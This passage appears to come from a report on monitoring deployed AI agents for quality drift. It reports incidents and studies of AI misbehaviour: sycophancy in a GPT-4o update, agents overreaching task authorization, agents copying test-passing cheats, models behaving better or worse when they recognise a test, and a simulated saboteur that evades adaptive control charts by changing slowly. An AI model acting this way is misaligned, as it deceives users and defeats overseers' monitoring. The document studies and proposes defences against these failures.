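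All of this assumes that the owner controls when changes take effect. A device maker can hold back a retrained model until it passes, but if a company rents its model, the provider may already have replaced it. The owner therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version and requires enough notice to test its successor. The provider will still retire the old version eventually. If the new one has failed its tests by that date, the owner will have no approved agent, so the plan should specify who will handle the claims.

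## Two faults in deployed chatbots that release checks missed

An agent's owner who rents the underlying model relies on the provider to notice when it gets worse. In 2025 the release checks at OpenAI and Anthropic missed faults that users then noticed, and both companies published detailed accounts of what went wrong. OpenAI had changed how it trained a model and had no release test for the resulting behavior. At Anthropic, faults had developed in the servers and software that ran the models, though the models themselves had not changed.

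### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

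OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and adjusting the models to favor answers that score well. The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

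Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, so training now favors flattery even though neither signal has changed.

### The checks it passed

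OpenAI's automated tests of the new version, including those of its behavior, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group of users given the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems and its published rules for model behavior discouraged it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

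OpenAI then watched usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In drug manufacturing terms, sycophancy was an unmeasured quality attribute, like the NDMA in valsartan, and the testers' unease was an overruled signal. A control chart would not have shown the problem because sycophancy wasn't being tracked, and a chart of users' ratings might even have shown an improvement. There was no numerical limit for the update to exceed. A rule requiring review when reward signals change would have applied, but OpenAI was already assessing the update, and repeating the same tests would probably have produced the same result.

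A suitable test could have caught the fault before release. Suppose OpenAI had 500 prompts that invited flattery, and earlier versions responded with flattery to 5% of them. The upper control limit would be 7.9%. If the update doubled the rate to 10%, a single run would have about a 94% chance of exceeding that limit.

The testers' unease could have prompted someone to write such a test. It is less clear that their unease should have blocked the release, since OpenAI has not said how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A more modest rule would require someone to explain testers' unfamiliar impressions before release, for instance by reading a few hundred conversations from the A/B test. Huahai needed the same rule for the unexplained peak in its solvent tests.

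OpenAI went further and committed to treating issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced this update because it expected the effect to be small, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in the future.

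### Three bugs in the servers that ran Claude

In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model was a file that never changed, that every server ran the same software, and that the company could not see "anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The faults of August and September 2025 arose outside that file. By then Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of chip, each needing its own optimizations. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs.

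The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's system wrongly sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

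The second bug came from a misconfiguration on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should have been very unlikely, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious errors in code. It affected Sonnet 4 until September 2 and, according to a company notice that Willison (2025) reproduced, Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

The third bug could instead remove the most probable token from the candidates. Anthropic had found a similar fault in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code that chooses tokens and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chips were processing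 together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

### Why Anthropic took a month to find the first bug

Anthropic checked changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. None of these caught the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If an agent writes a faulty line of code but then notices and corrects it, a test that scores only the finished task records a pass.

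Users began complaining in early August, but their reports at first looked like normal variation. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic also admitted to relying too much on noisy evaluations. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's traffic change. The company fixed the routing on September 4, thirty days after the bug began. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

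In manufacturing terms, the recipe was unchanged but the equipment was faulty. A chart of Claude's overall failure rate would have been a poor way to detect the first bug. Suppose requests normally fail 5% of the time and misrouted ones fail 10% of the time. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate rises only to 5.04%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, Anthropic would have had to grade about 1.8 million requests. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, the overall rate would have been 5.8%, and about 4,800 graded requests would have been enough. An overall chart could therefore plausibly have revealed the bug around August 31, but not in its first three weeks.

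A separate chart for each group of servers would have worked far better. About 150 misrouted requests would be enough to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 5% one, even when they made up less than 1% of traffic. Better still, software could have checked every request for a mismatch between its length and the server that received it. Monitoring this process parameter could have exposed the error on August 5 without anyone grading an answer.

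The other two bugs also called for specific tests. Software can count Thai characters in answers to English questions, and Anthropic added a check of this kind to its release process. For the third bug, engineers could have compared the shortcut with an exact calculation under many different loads. The code rewrite was a trigger for testing, but testing helps only if it can detect the bug.

A limit on failures might not have caught any of this. Suppose the refund agent normally makes wrong payments in 0.1% of cases, but in 1% of cases on a faulty server. If faulty servers handle 16% of its cases, its overall rate is 0.24%, less than half its limit of 0.5%.

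An owner also has to know where the model runs. Misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% through Google's. Two companies with identical agents could therefore have had quite different rates of misrouting in August, and evidence from one would have been of little use in judging the other.

### The same pattern in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic published another postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users had been complaining for weeks, and the company traced their complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

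- On March 4 it reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which it accepted. Users did not, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26 it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The deletion was supposed to happen once, but a bug repeated it at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test.
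- On April 16 it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, no more than 100 in a final answer. Weeks of testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

One customer had measured the decline. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, according to the news report *Mystery solved* (2026). An agent's owner who keeps full records could run a similar analysis.

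After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on its live systems. In 2026 it immediately confirmed that its servers were unaffected, which is consistent with better testing there, but it did not say whether the promised tests were running. Its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. The company then promised to run a broad set of tests after every change to Claude Code's instructions, release riskier changes gradually, and have more staff use the same version as customers. OpenAI had already moved its staff to the public setup in October 2025 while investigating complaints about Codex, its programming agent.

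A milder fault tested OpenAI's commitments. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, the company checked the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few odd references to goblins asked to include the word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The researcher's informal impression did lead to a measurement, but OpenAI did not find the result alarming and traced the cause only after a larger increase in GPT-5.4.

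The cause was again a reward signal. OpenAI had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward that tended to favor mentions of such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The habit then spread to answers without the personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

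A test for sycophancy would not have found this fault. Charting every word might have, but with 50,000 words and the usual control limits, about 135 would raise false alarms each time. The owner would have to review only the largest or recurring changes.

### How long the faults lasted

| Fault | Introduced | Withdrawn or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | April 28 | 4 |
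| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Unlikely tokens in Claude's answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Likeliest token dropped | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 12 | about 17 |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Reasoning deleted at every turn | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Limits on answer length | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

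(Where a fault affected several models, the end date is for the last confirmed one. The full repair of the routing bug took until September 18.)

Scheduled reviews would not have reliably caught these faults. If an owner had held reviews every five weeks, the interval that the micro1 data suggested, the chance of one falling during the longest fault would have been 97%, but only 11% for each of the two four-day faults. A review held during a fault would also have needed a test that could detect it. Scheduled reviews are better suited to slow changes like the spread of the goblins, which went on for months. The table leaves out any faults that nobody has noticed, which may have lasted longer.

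### Changes that should trigger a new assessment

These incidents suggest five kinds of change that should lead an owner to test again:

- The provider retrains or updates the model, even if it expects the effect to be subtle. The owner should repeat the tests for known failures and have people read some conversations without a checklist.
- The provider changes the chips, the routing of requests or the code that chooses tokens. The same cases should go through both the old and new arrangements, with separate results for each group of servers.
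- Someone removes a workaround or safeguard. The new tests should cover the original fault and the conditions in which the workaround operated.
- Someone edits the instructions or changes a default, such as the amount of reasoning. The owner should test every model that will receive the change, since an instruction written for one model can harm another.
- Someone changes what the agent keeps from earlier in its work. The tests should include long sessions and ones that a user resumes after a break.

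*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) gives another reason for the last of these. When a Codex session becomes too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary. OpenAI found that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session grew, and that more sessions were being summarized, so the mix of work had shifted toward conditions in which the agent did worse.

A rise in complaints, or a tester's concern that no one can explain, should also prompt an assessment when nobody has declared a change. The owner should compare the date of the rise or the concern with a log of recent changes, including those that seemed routine.

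Testing everything after every change would require running too many cases. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that five programming agents averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. At 18 releases, the refund agent's 1,260-case test would require 22,680 cases a week.

The same study ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, the software around a model, on 50 programming tasks, using the same model throughout. The success rate did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Quality most often fell after changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context, which suggests concentrating checks there. Changes to security features were usually harmless. Every documented decline had passed the project's automated checks. With 50 tasks, though, one extra failure lowers the score by two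 percentage points, so the ranking of risky components is only a rough guide.

An owner's contract with the provider could require notice of these changes as well as of new model versions. InfoQ (2026) quoted a user who asked Anthropic to "at least tell users when the system prompt has changed". But a provider can't give notice of a bug it hasn't found. The owner could look for such bugs by running a fixed set of cases every day and comparing the results with earlier ones. Of 200 daily cases, only one or two would have reached a faulty server in the first weeks of August 2025, but about 32 would have at the August 31 rate.

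## Experiments in tracking changes in agents' behavior

An owner who runs the same cases every day has to compare today's answers with last month's, and to plot them on a control chart, the owner must first turn them into numbers. The owner could plot the share of cases that failed, but failures may be too rare to reveal a change. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the behavior itself, for example by how far an agent's answers have moved from its earlier ones.

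### Turning answers into coordinates

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) build a control chart for groups of agents that talk to one another. They ask every agent the same questions at regular intervals. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between lists across all the questions measures how much two agents differ, or how much one agent has changed between two times.

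Multidimensional scaling maps agents from the distances between them, just as one could draw a map from a table of distances between cities. Agents that answer alike end up close together. Helm and colleagues then repeat the procedure for the group as a whole. They measure how much the agents' positions differ between one time and another, and reduce the result to a single coordinate for each time, which they plot on the control chart.

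If the coordinate moves, the answers have changed, but someone has to read them to find out whether they got worse, because neither direction is inherently good or bad.

It is also easy to set the wrong limits for such measures. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) similarly propose comparing an agent's written reasoning with an approved baseline. In their simulation of 17 agents, a common way of setting the threshold flagged about 90% of the normal agents in the highest-risk tier. This was an artifact of sample size and disappeared when they set the threshold using the same calculation as in live monitoring.

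### Why a fixed baseline fails

Helm and colleagues tested their chart on five simulated agents that used the language model GPT-4o-mini and had 50 questions to answer. Forty of the answers never changed, while the other ten changed from time to time, as the answer to a question about the weather would. Each agent started with a fifth of the answers and learned the rest by questioning the others.

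Agents that never replaced an existing answer soon scored about 20% on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that favored recent information did much better. Their behavior kept changing, but an owner would want this kind of change.

A chart with fixed limits, calculated from steps 100 to 300 of the simulation, gave repeated false alarms as the group's coordinate drifted below the lower limit. The researchers also tried an adaptive chart, which recalculates its limits at every step from the previous 200 steps. The coordinate stayed mostly within those limits.

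If the values are independent and normally distributed, limits based on 200 past values give a false alarm about 0.3% of the time, and limits based on only ten give one 1.9% of the time. Few owners would have 200 values, because collecting them at one a week would take almost four years.

### How an adaptive chart can accept decline

The researchers then made one of the five agents sabotage the others. From step 400, it answered some of their questions with a fixed phrase instead of the right answer, eventually 75% of the time. The adaptive chart gave several alarms in a row when the agent reached that rate within ten steps. When the increase took 800 steps, the limits moved along with the coordinate and the chart looked largely normal. Yet the honest agents' accuracy settled at a lower level after the slow attack than after the fast one, from which it partly recovered.

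Helm and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times under each of three conditions: no saboteur, a saboteur that took 100 steps, and one that took 800. To save money, they replaced the language model with a simple program that behaved similarly. The slower attack set off fewer alarms at every sensitivity they tried. With limits at five standard deviations, the slower attack was almost indistinguishable from no attack.

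The experiments also included simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents. In one, 100 saboteurs spread their phrase to 57% of the other agents, yet the chart gave fewer alarms than in matching networks without saboteurs. Results in other settings were less worrying. When the agents had only 50 questions to discuss, a single saboteur spread its phrase to every agent, but the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80% in networks of 1,000 or more agents.

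Even a sudden change eventually disappears from an adaptive chart. After 200 steps, the limits are based entirely on values from after the change, and the chart gives no more alarms than it did before. A gradual change may never stand out. Suppose a weekly measure rises by 0.05 standard deviations a week, and the owner sets limits from the previous 20 weeks. Each new value is, on average, only about half a standard deviation above the recent mean. After two years the measure has risen by 5.2 standard deviations, and the chart still looks normal. With fixed limits, the average would have reached the upper limit after 60 weeks.

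Helm and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that saboteurs who act slowly enough can shift a group's behavior without noticeably raising the alarm rate. They conjecture that no monitor can catch every adversary without ever flagging legitimate learning.

The choice is easier for an owner who also grades answers. In the simulation, the honest agents' accuracy fell during the slow attack, so a chart of graded answers might have exposed the attack. The owner could use an adaptive chart to catch sudden changes and also keep a fixed baseline from the last approval. The owner would change that baseline only as part of a renewal decision based on graded cases.

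These experiments used simple agents that mostly looked up stored answers. The researchers also calculated the coordinates from the whole record, including later steps that a live monitor would not yet have. A live monitor would have to use a fixed map based on an early period, and an agent already misbehaving then would distort the map.

### Adding up small changes

Change-point detection looks for the moment when a process began to behave differently. Xie proposes alarms of this kind for language models, based on a score for each interaction. Because earlier interactions influence later ones, Xie suggests looking for a change in how the scores behave given what came before. After an alarm, the owner may have to suspend old estimates of the system's reliability and rebuild them from new data. Xie's article is a position paper and reports no experiments.

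One of the simplest detection rules is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. A normal control chart judges each point separately, so it wastes the evidence in a run of slightly high values. CUSUM adds them up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university course slides, gives the rule for detecting a rise:

*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ − *k*)

Here *z*ₙ is the number of standard deviations by which the latest value exceeds the baseline mean. The allowance *k* is half the size of the shift the owner wants to detect. Subtracting it pulls the sum back toward zero when nothing has changed, and the sum never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when *C* exceeds a threshold *h*.

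Suppose the refund agent normally needs an average of 6.0 messages to settle a claim, and the weekly average has a standard deviation of 0.2. The owner wants to detect a rise of one standard deviation, so *k* is 0.5. Setting *h* at 3.5 gives one false alarm every 200 weeks on average.

| Week | Messages per claim | *z* | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.06 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.84 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.28 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
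| 4 | 6.14 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 6.32 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 6.08 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 6.30 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 6.24 | 1.2 | 3.8 |

The alarm comes in week 8, although no single week comes close to the usual control limit of 6.6. The last zero is in week 2, which suggests that the change began in week 3. The owner can then look for a cause around that time.

CUSUM detects small, lasting shifts much faster than an ordinary chart. With *h* at about 5.1, it gives a false alarm every 1,000 weeks and takes about 10 weeks to detect a rise of one standard deviation. A chart with a single upper limit at three standard deviations takes 44 weeks and gives false alarms slightly more often.

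These figures assume that the weekly values are independent. If each week's value has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, the rule in the table gives a false alarm every 38 weeks instead of every 200. The usual remedy is to predict each value from earlier ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

CUSUM also needs a reliable baseline. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classic methods often set thresholds by assuming a known or simple distribution before the change, which is impractical for free text. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to running agents by adding up how surprising several signals are, rather than analyzing the text directly. An owner who keeps updating the baseline from recent data brings back the adaptive chart's weakness, as Helm and colleagues note.

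Sometimes accuracy starts to fall before a baseline can be established. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested models in 100-turn conversations where they had to keep track of, for example, a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within roughly 20 turns, and neither CUSUM nor four other detectors gave reliable warning. Replacing the history with a correct summary of the current state kept accuracy more than 50 percentage points higher. The models were fairly old and small, and a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, was excluded because the tasks were too easy for it.

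Pooling conversations makes smaller falls in accuracy detectable. In Şenol's simulations, a monitor of a single conversation had an 80% chance of detecting a fall within 33 turns only if the fall was about 50 percentage points. With 18 conversations pooled, it could detect a fall of 10 points. CUSUM therefore suits an owner who tracks many customers' cases together better than one who wants to detect a problem in a single conversation.

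### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines twelve measures into one score, the Agent Stability Index. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable.

| Category | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 30% | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 25% | Choice of tools; order of use; values passed to them |
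| Coordination between agents | 25% | Rate of agreement; messages needed to hand over a task; whether agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioral boundaries | 20% | Variation in answer length; new kinds of error; how often people intervene |

Measures within a category count equally. Software calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift if the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows.

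The weights can hide a serious problem. If every measure of behavioral boundaries fell to zero while the other nine measures stayed perfect, the index would be 0.80, which would not trigger an alarm. A rise in human interventions alone could lower the index by at most 0.07. Rath gives no evidence that the weights reflect how much harm each change could do.

The data come from 847 simulated workflows. A passage on the study's limitations mentions enterprise applications in financial services, but the methods section describes only simulation. Agents with a low index completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable agents. The low-index agents also needed about three times as many human interventions, but the index includes the intervention rate, so that result is partly circular. Nobody has shown that a falling index predicts failures in real use.

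Şenol's conversations give a reason to doubt that stability means safety. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, while the similarity of its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model had settled on a wrong account of the facts and kept repeating it. Şenol did not test Rath's index, but the index's first measure also gives higher scores to similar answers.

The twelve measures could still be useful separately. If the refund agent starts using its tools in a different order, the owner has something specific to investigate. A single score discards that information and cannot replace a graded failure rate.

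### How often agents exceed their authority

Some failures are specific enough for software to count. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng et al., 2026) measures how often agents go beyond what a task permits when no attacker is involved. An agent drafting a follow-up email, for example, may already have the contact record it needs but search a manager's mailbox anyway to improve the draft. The paper calls this "authorization drift", but it measures overreach within a single task, not a change over months.

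The evaluation covered 13 models in 25,207 runs on 648 tasks with simulated tools. Each task was meant to have a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that broke the rules. The rules could concern the data an agent used, its tools, the scope of its work or when it should stop. Software compared the agent's actions with a list of known violations, and a language model judged whether the agent had finished the task.

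| Model | Tasks finished | Runs with overreach | Finished without overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

More capable models tended to overreach more, and the model with the lowest rate rarely finished its work. An owner who set a limit on overreach alone might therefore approve an agent that does almost nothing. When the software around Qwen3.6-35B-A3B required it to plan before acting, overreach fell from 61% to 8% of runs, but the share of runs without overreach that it finished also fell, from 94% to 23%. Gathering too much data was the most common violation for almost every model.

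Overreach was usually avoidable. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run by one of the eight models finished the work within the rules. The rates were also steady over four rounds of the same tasks, with no model's standard deviation above two percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 1.1 points, which would put three-standard-deviation limits at about 54% and 60%, so an owner who repeated the tests could detect quite a small change. This is another example of a process that is stable but unacceptable.

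The rates are a poor guide to how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents. Two models tried each task during development, and a task passed the automated check only if at least two of their eight runs broke a rule. Tasks that kept failing this check went to human reviewers. One of the two models was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so this selection may have inflated its rate.

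One person also audited 20 tasks, and only 12 passed every check. Six had a faulty permitted route, and six had faulty criteria for success. With such a small sample, the share of sound tasks in the full set could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The software also misses violations that are not on its list, which would make the measured violation rates too low.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

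All these measures can be misleading if one agent's behavior depends on what others have done. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The agents were instructed not to write code just to pass the tests and to report a task they could not complete.

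When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which labeled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

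Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. In another experiment, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents may copy a cheat partly because an acceptance label makes it seem permitted and partly because they can learn the method from the record.

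Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbors' unlabeled code. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison doesn't prove copying, since a problem that is easy to cheat on would raise the rate for both an agent and its neighbors. The experiments in which Vaid controlled what agents saw are stronger evidence of copying.

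None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved to a second problem. Warnings from honest agents held cheating on the first problem to 12%, compared with 30% without them. Warnings were much less effective once the record labeled a cheat as accepted. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not measure how often such outbreaks start in real deployments.

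They do show why an owner cannot treat agents with a shared record as independent. Suppose single agents cheat 7% of the time in tests, and the owner then puts 16 of them in a team. The chance that at least one cheats in the first round is 69%. If the system accepts that cheat and Vaid's rates apply, 94% of the team will cheat in the next round, compared with 4% if nobody cheats in the first. Across many teams, the average rate in the second round would be about 66%, more than nine times the rate in the original tests.

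Few teams would be close to that average, because most would have about 15 cheats or about one. Collecting more data from the same teams would not help much either. With agents this strongly correlated, 1,600 agents in 100 teams provide about as much information as 130 independent agents. The rule of three would be badly wrong, since 600 clean runs from one team might mean only that no agent had started cheating.

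An owner should therefore test agents in the teams they will work in, and some of these tests should include an accepted cheat planted in the record. The owner should calculate the uncertainty from the number of separate teams. The approved envelope should specify whose work an agent may read, and giving it access to a new shared record should trigger a new assessment. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test that.

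## Tests drawn from real use, and models that recognize tests

An AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, whereas a tablet has the same strength whether or not a laboratory samples it. Researchers call the ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness. An owner could therefore choose the right cases, grade them correctly and still misjudge how an agent treats customers.

Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays 1% of claims in normal work, twice its limit, but makes no wrong payments when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of the owner's test cases, its error rate in testing is 0.1%. It would then usually pass the owner's 1,260-case test, and a larger test would only measure that 0.1% rate more precisely.

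### How researchers measure awareness

The most direct method of checking whether models recognize tests is to show them the record of a conversation or task and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, and the share of answers pointing to a test became the record's score. The researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. The models reached between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

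Writing style affects these scores. All the models rated real conversations with Claude as less test-like than those with GPT or Gemini models. If a study took its real conversations from one company's model and its tests from another's, a difference in style could look like awareness of being tested.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted, so researchers also search its written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This method misses recognition the model does not write down. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% of those from a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognize tests less often, or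 it may write about them less.

Developers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. Anthropic linked such signs to a specific choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. An owner would need to know both to correct a test result.

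*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested. A post by Ivanov identifies the evaluator as Apollo and the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

### Does awareness make models behave better?

In several experiments, recognizing a test changed how models behaved. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that suppressing awareness led to more covert harmful behavior and adding it led to less. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes a training method that cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13.0% to 0.4%. Stated awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5% at the same time, and the researchers think awareness probably caused part of the improvement. Even if every run with stated awareness would otherwise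 have included a covert action, those runs would explain only about a third of the fall, so awareness cannot have caused most of it unless the model also recognized many tests without saying so.

More recently, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a larger effect in a quick, tentative experiment. The experiment added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, but if the effect is general, the 4.1% cheating rate that Gray Swan measured for Fable 5.2 may be too low for settings that look less like tests.

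OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose shifted its performance substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted it substantially in the other. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

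These results are compatible if an agent's behavior depends on what it thinks the test is for. The line that peralice added identified the situation as a test and behavior as the thing measured. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence might work around a restriction that it would respect in an office. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found something similar with an open model, Qwen3-32B. In a safety test, the model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities than when it treated them as a test of its limits.

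A model's awareness that it is being tested can raise or lower its failure rate, so an owner cannot apply a standard correction for it. Running the same cases with and without a line that states the test's purpose is more useful. If the failure rate changes a lot, neither figure is a reliable estimate of failures in real work.

### Rerunning real conversations

Another approach is to make tests from real use. OpenAI researchers proposed such "production evaluations" in December 2025, and the company tried them before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the fullest account of the method:

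1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of failure that nobody has listed.
4. Have another model, with fixed instructions, grade the replies for each known kind of failure. The resulting rates are the forecast.
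5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

The researchers applied this to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, using GPT-5 to grade 20 kinds of failure. The reruns looked much more like real use than ordinary tests did. When another copy of GPT-5.2 classified records as tests or real use, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of reruns and at least 98.9% of the records from every group of ordinary tests. Obvious features, such as exam-style questions, often made the tests recognizable.

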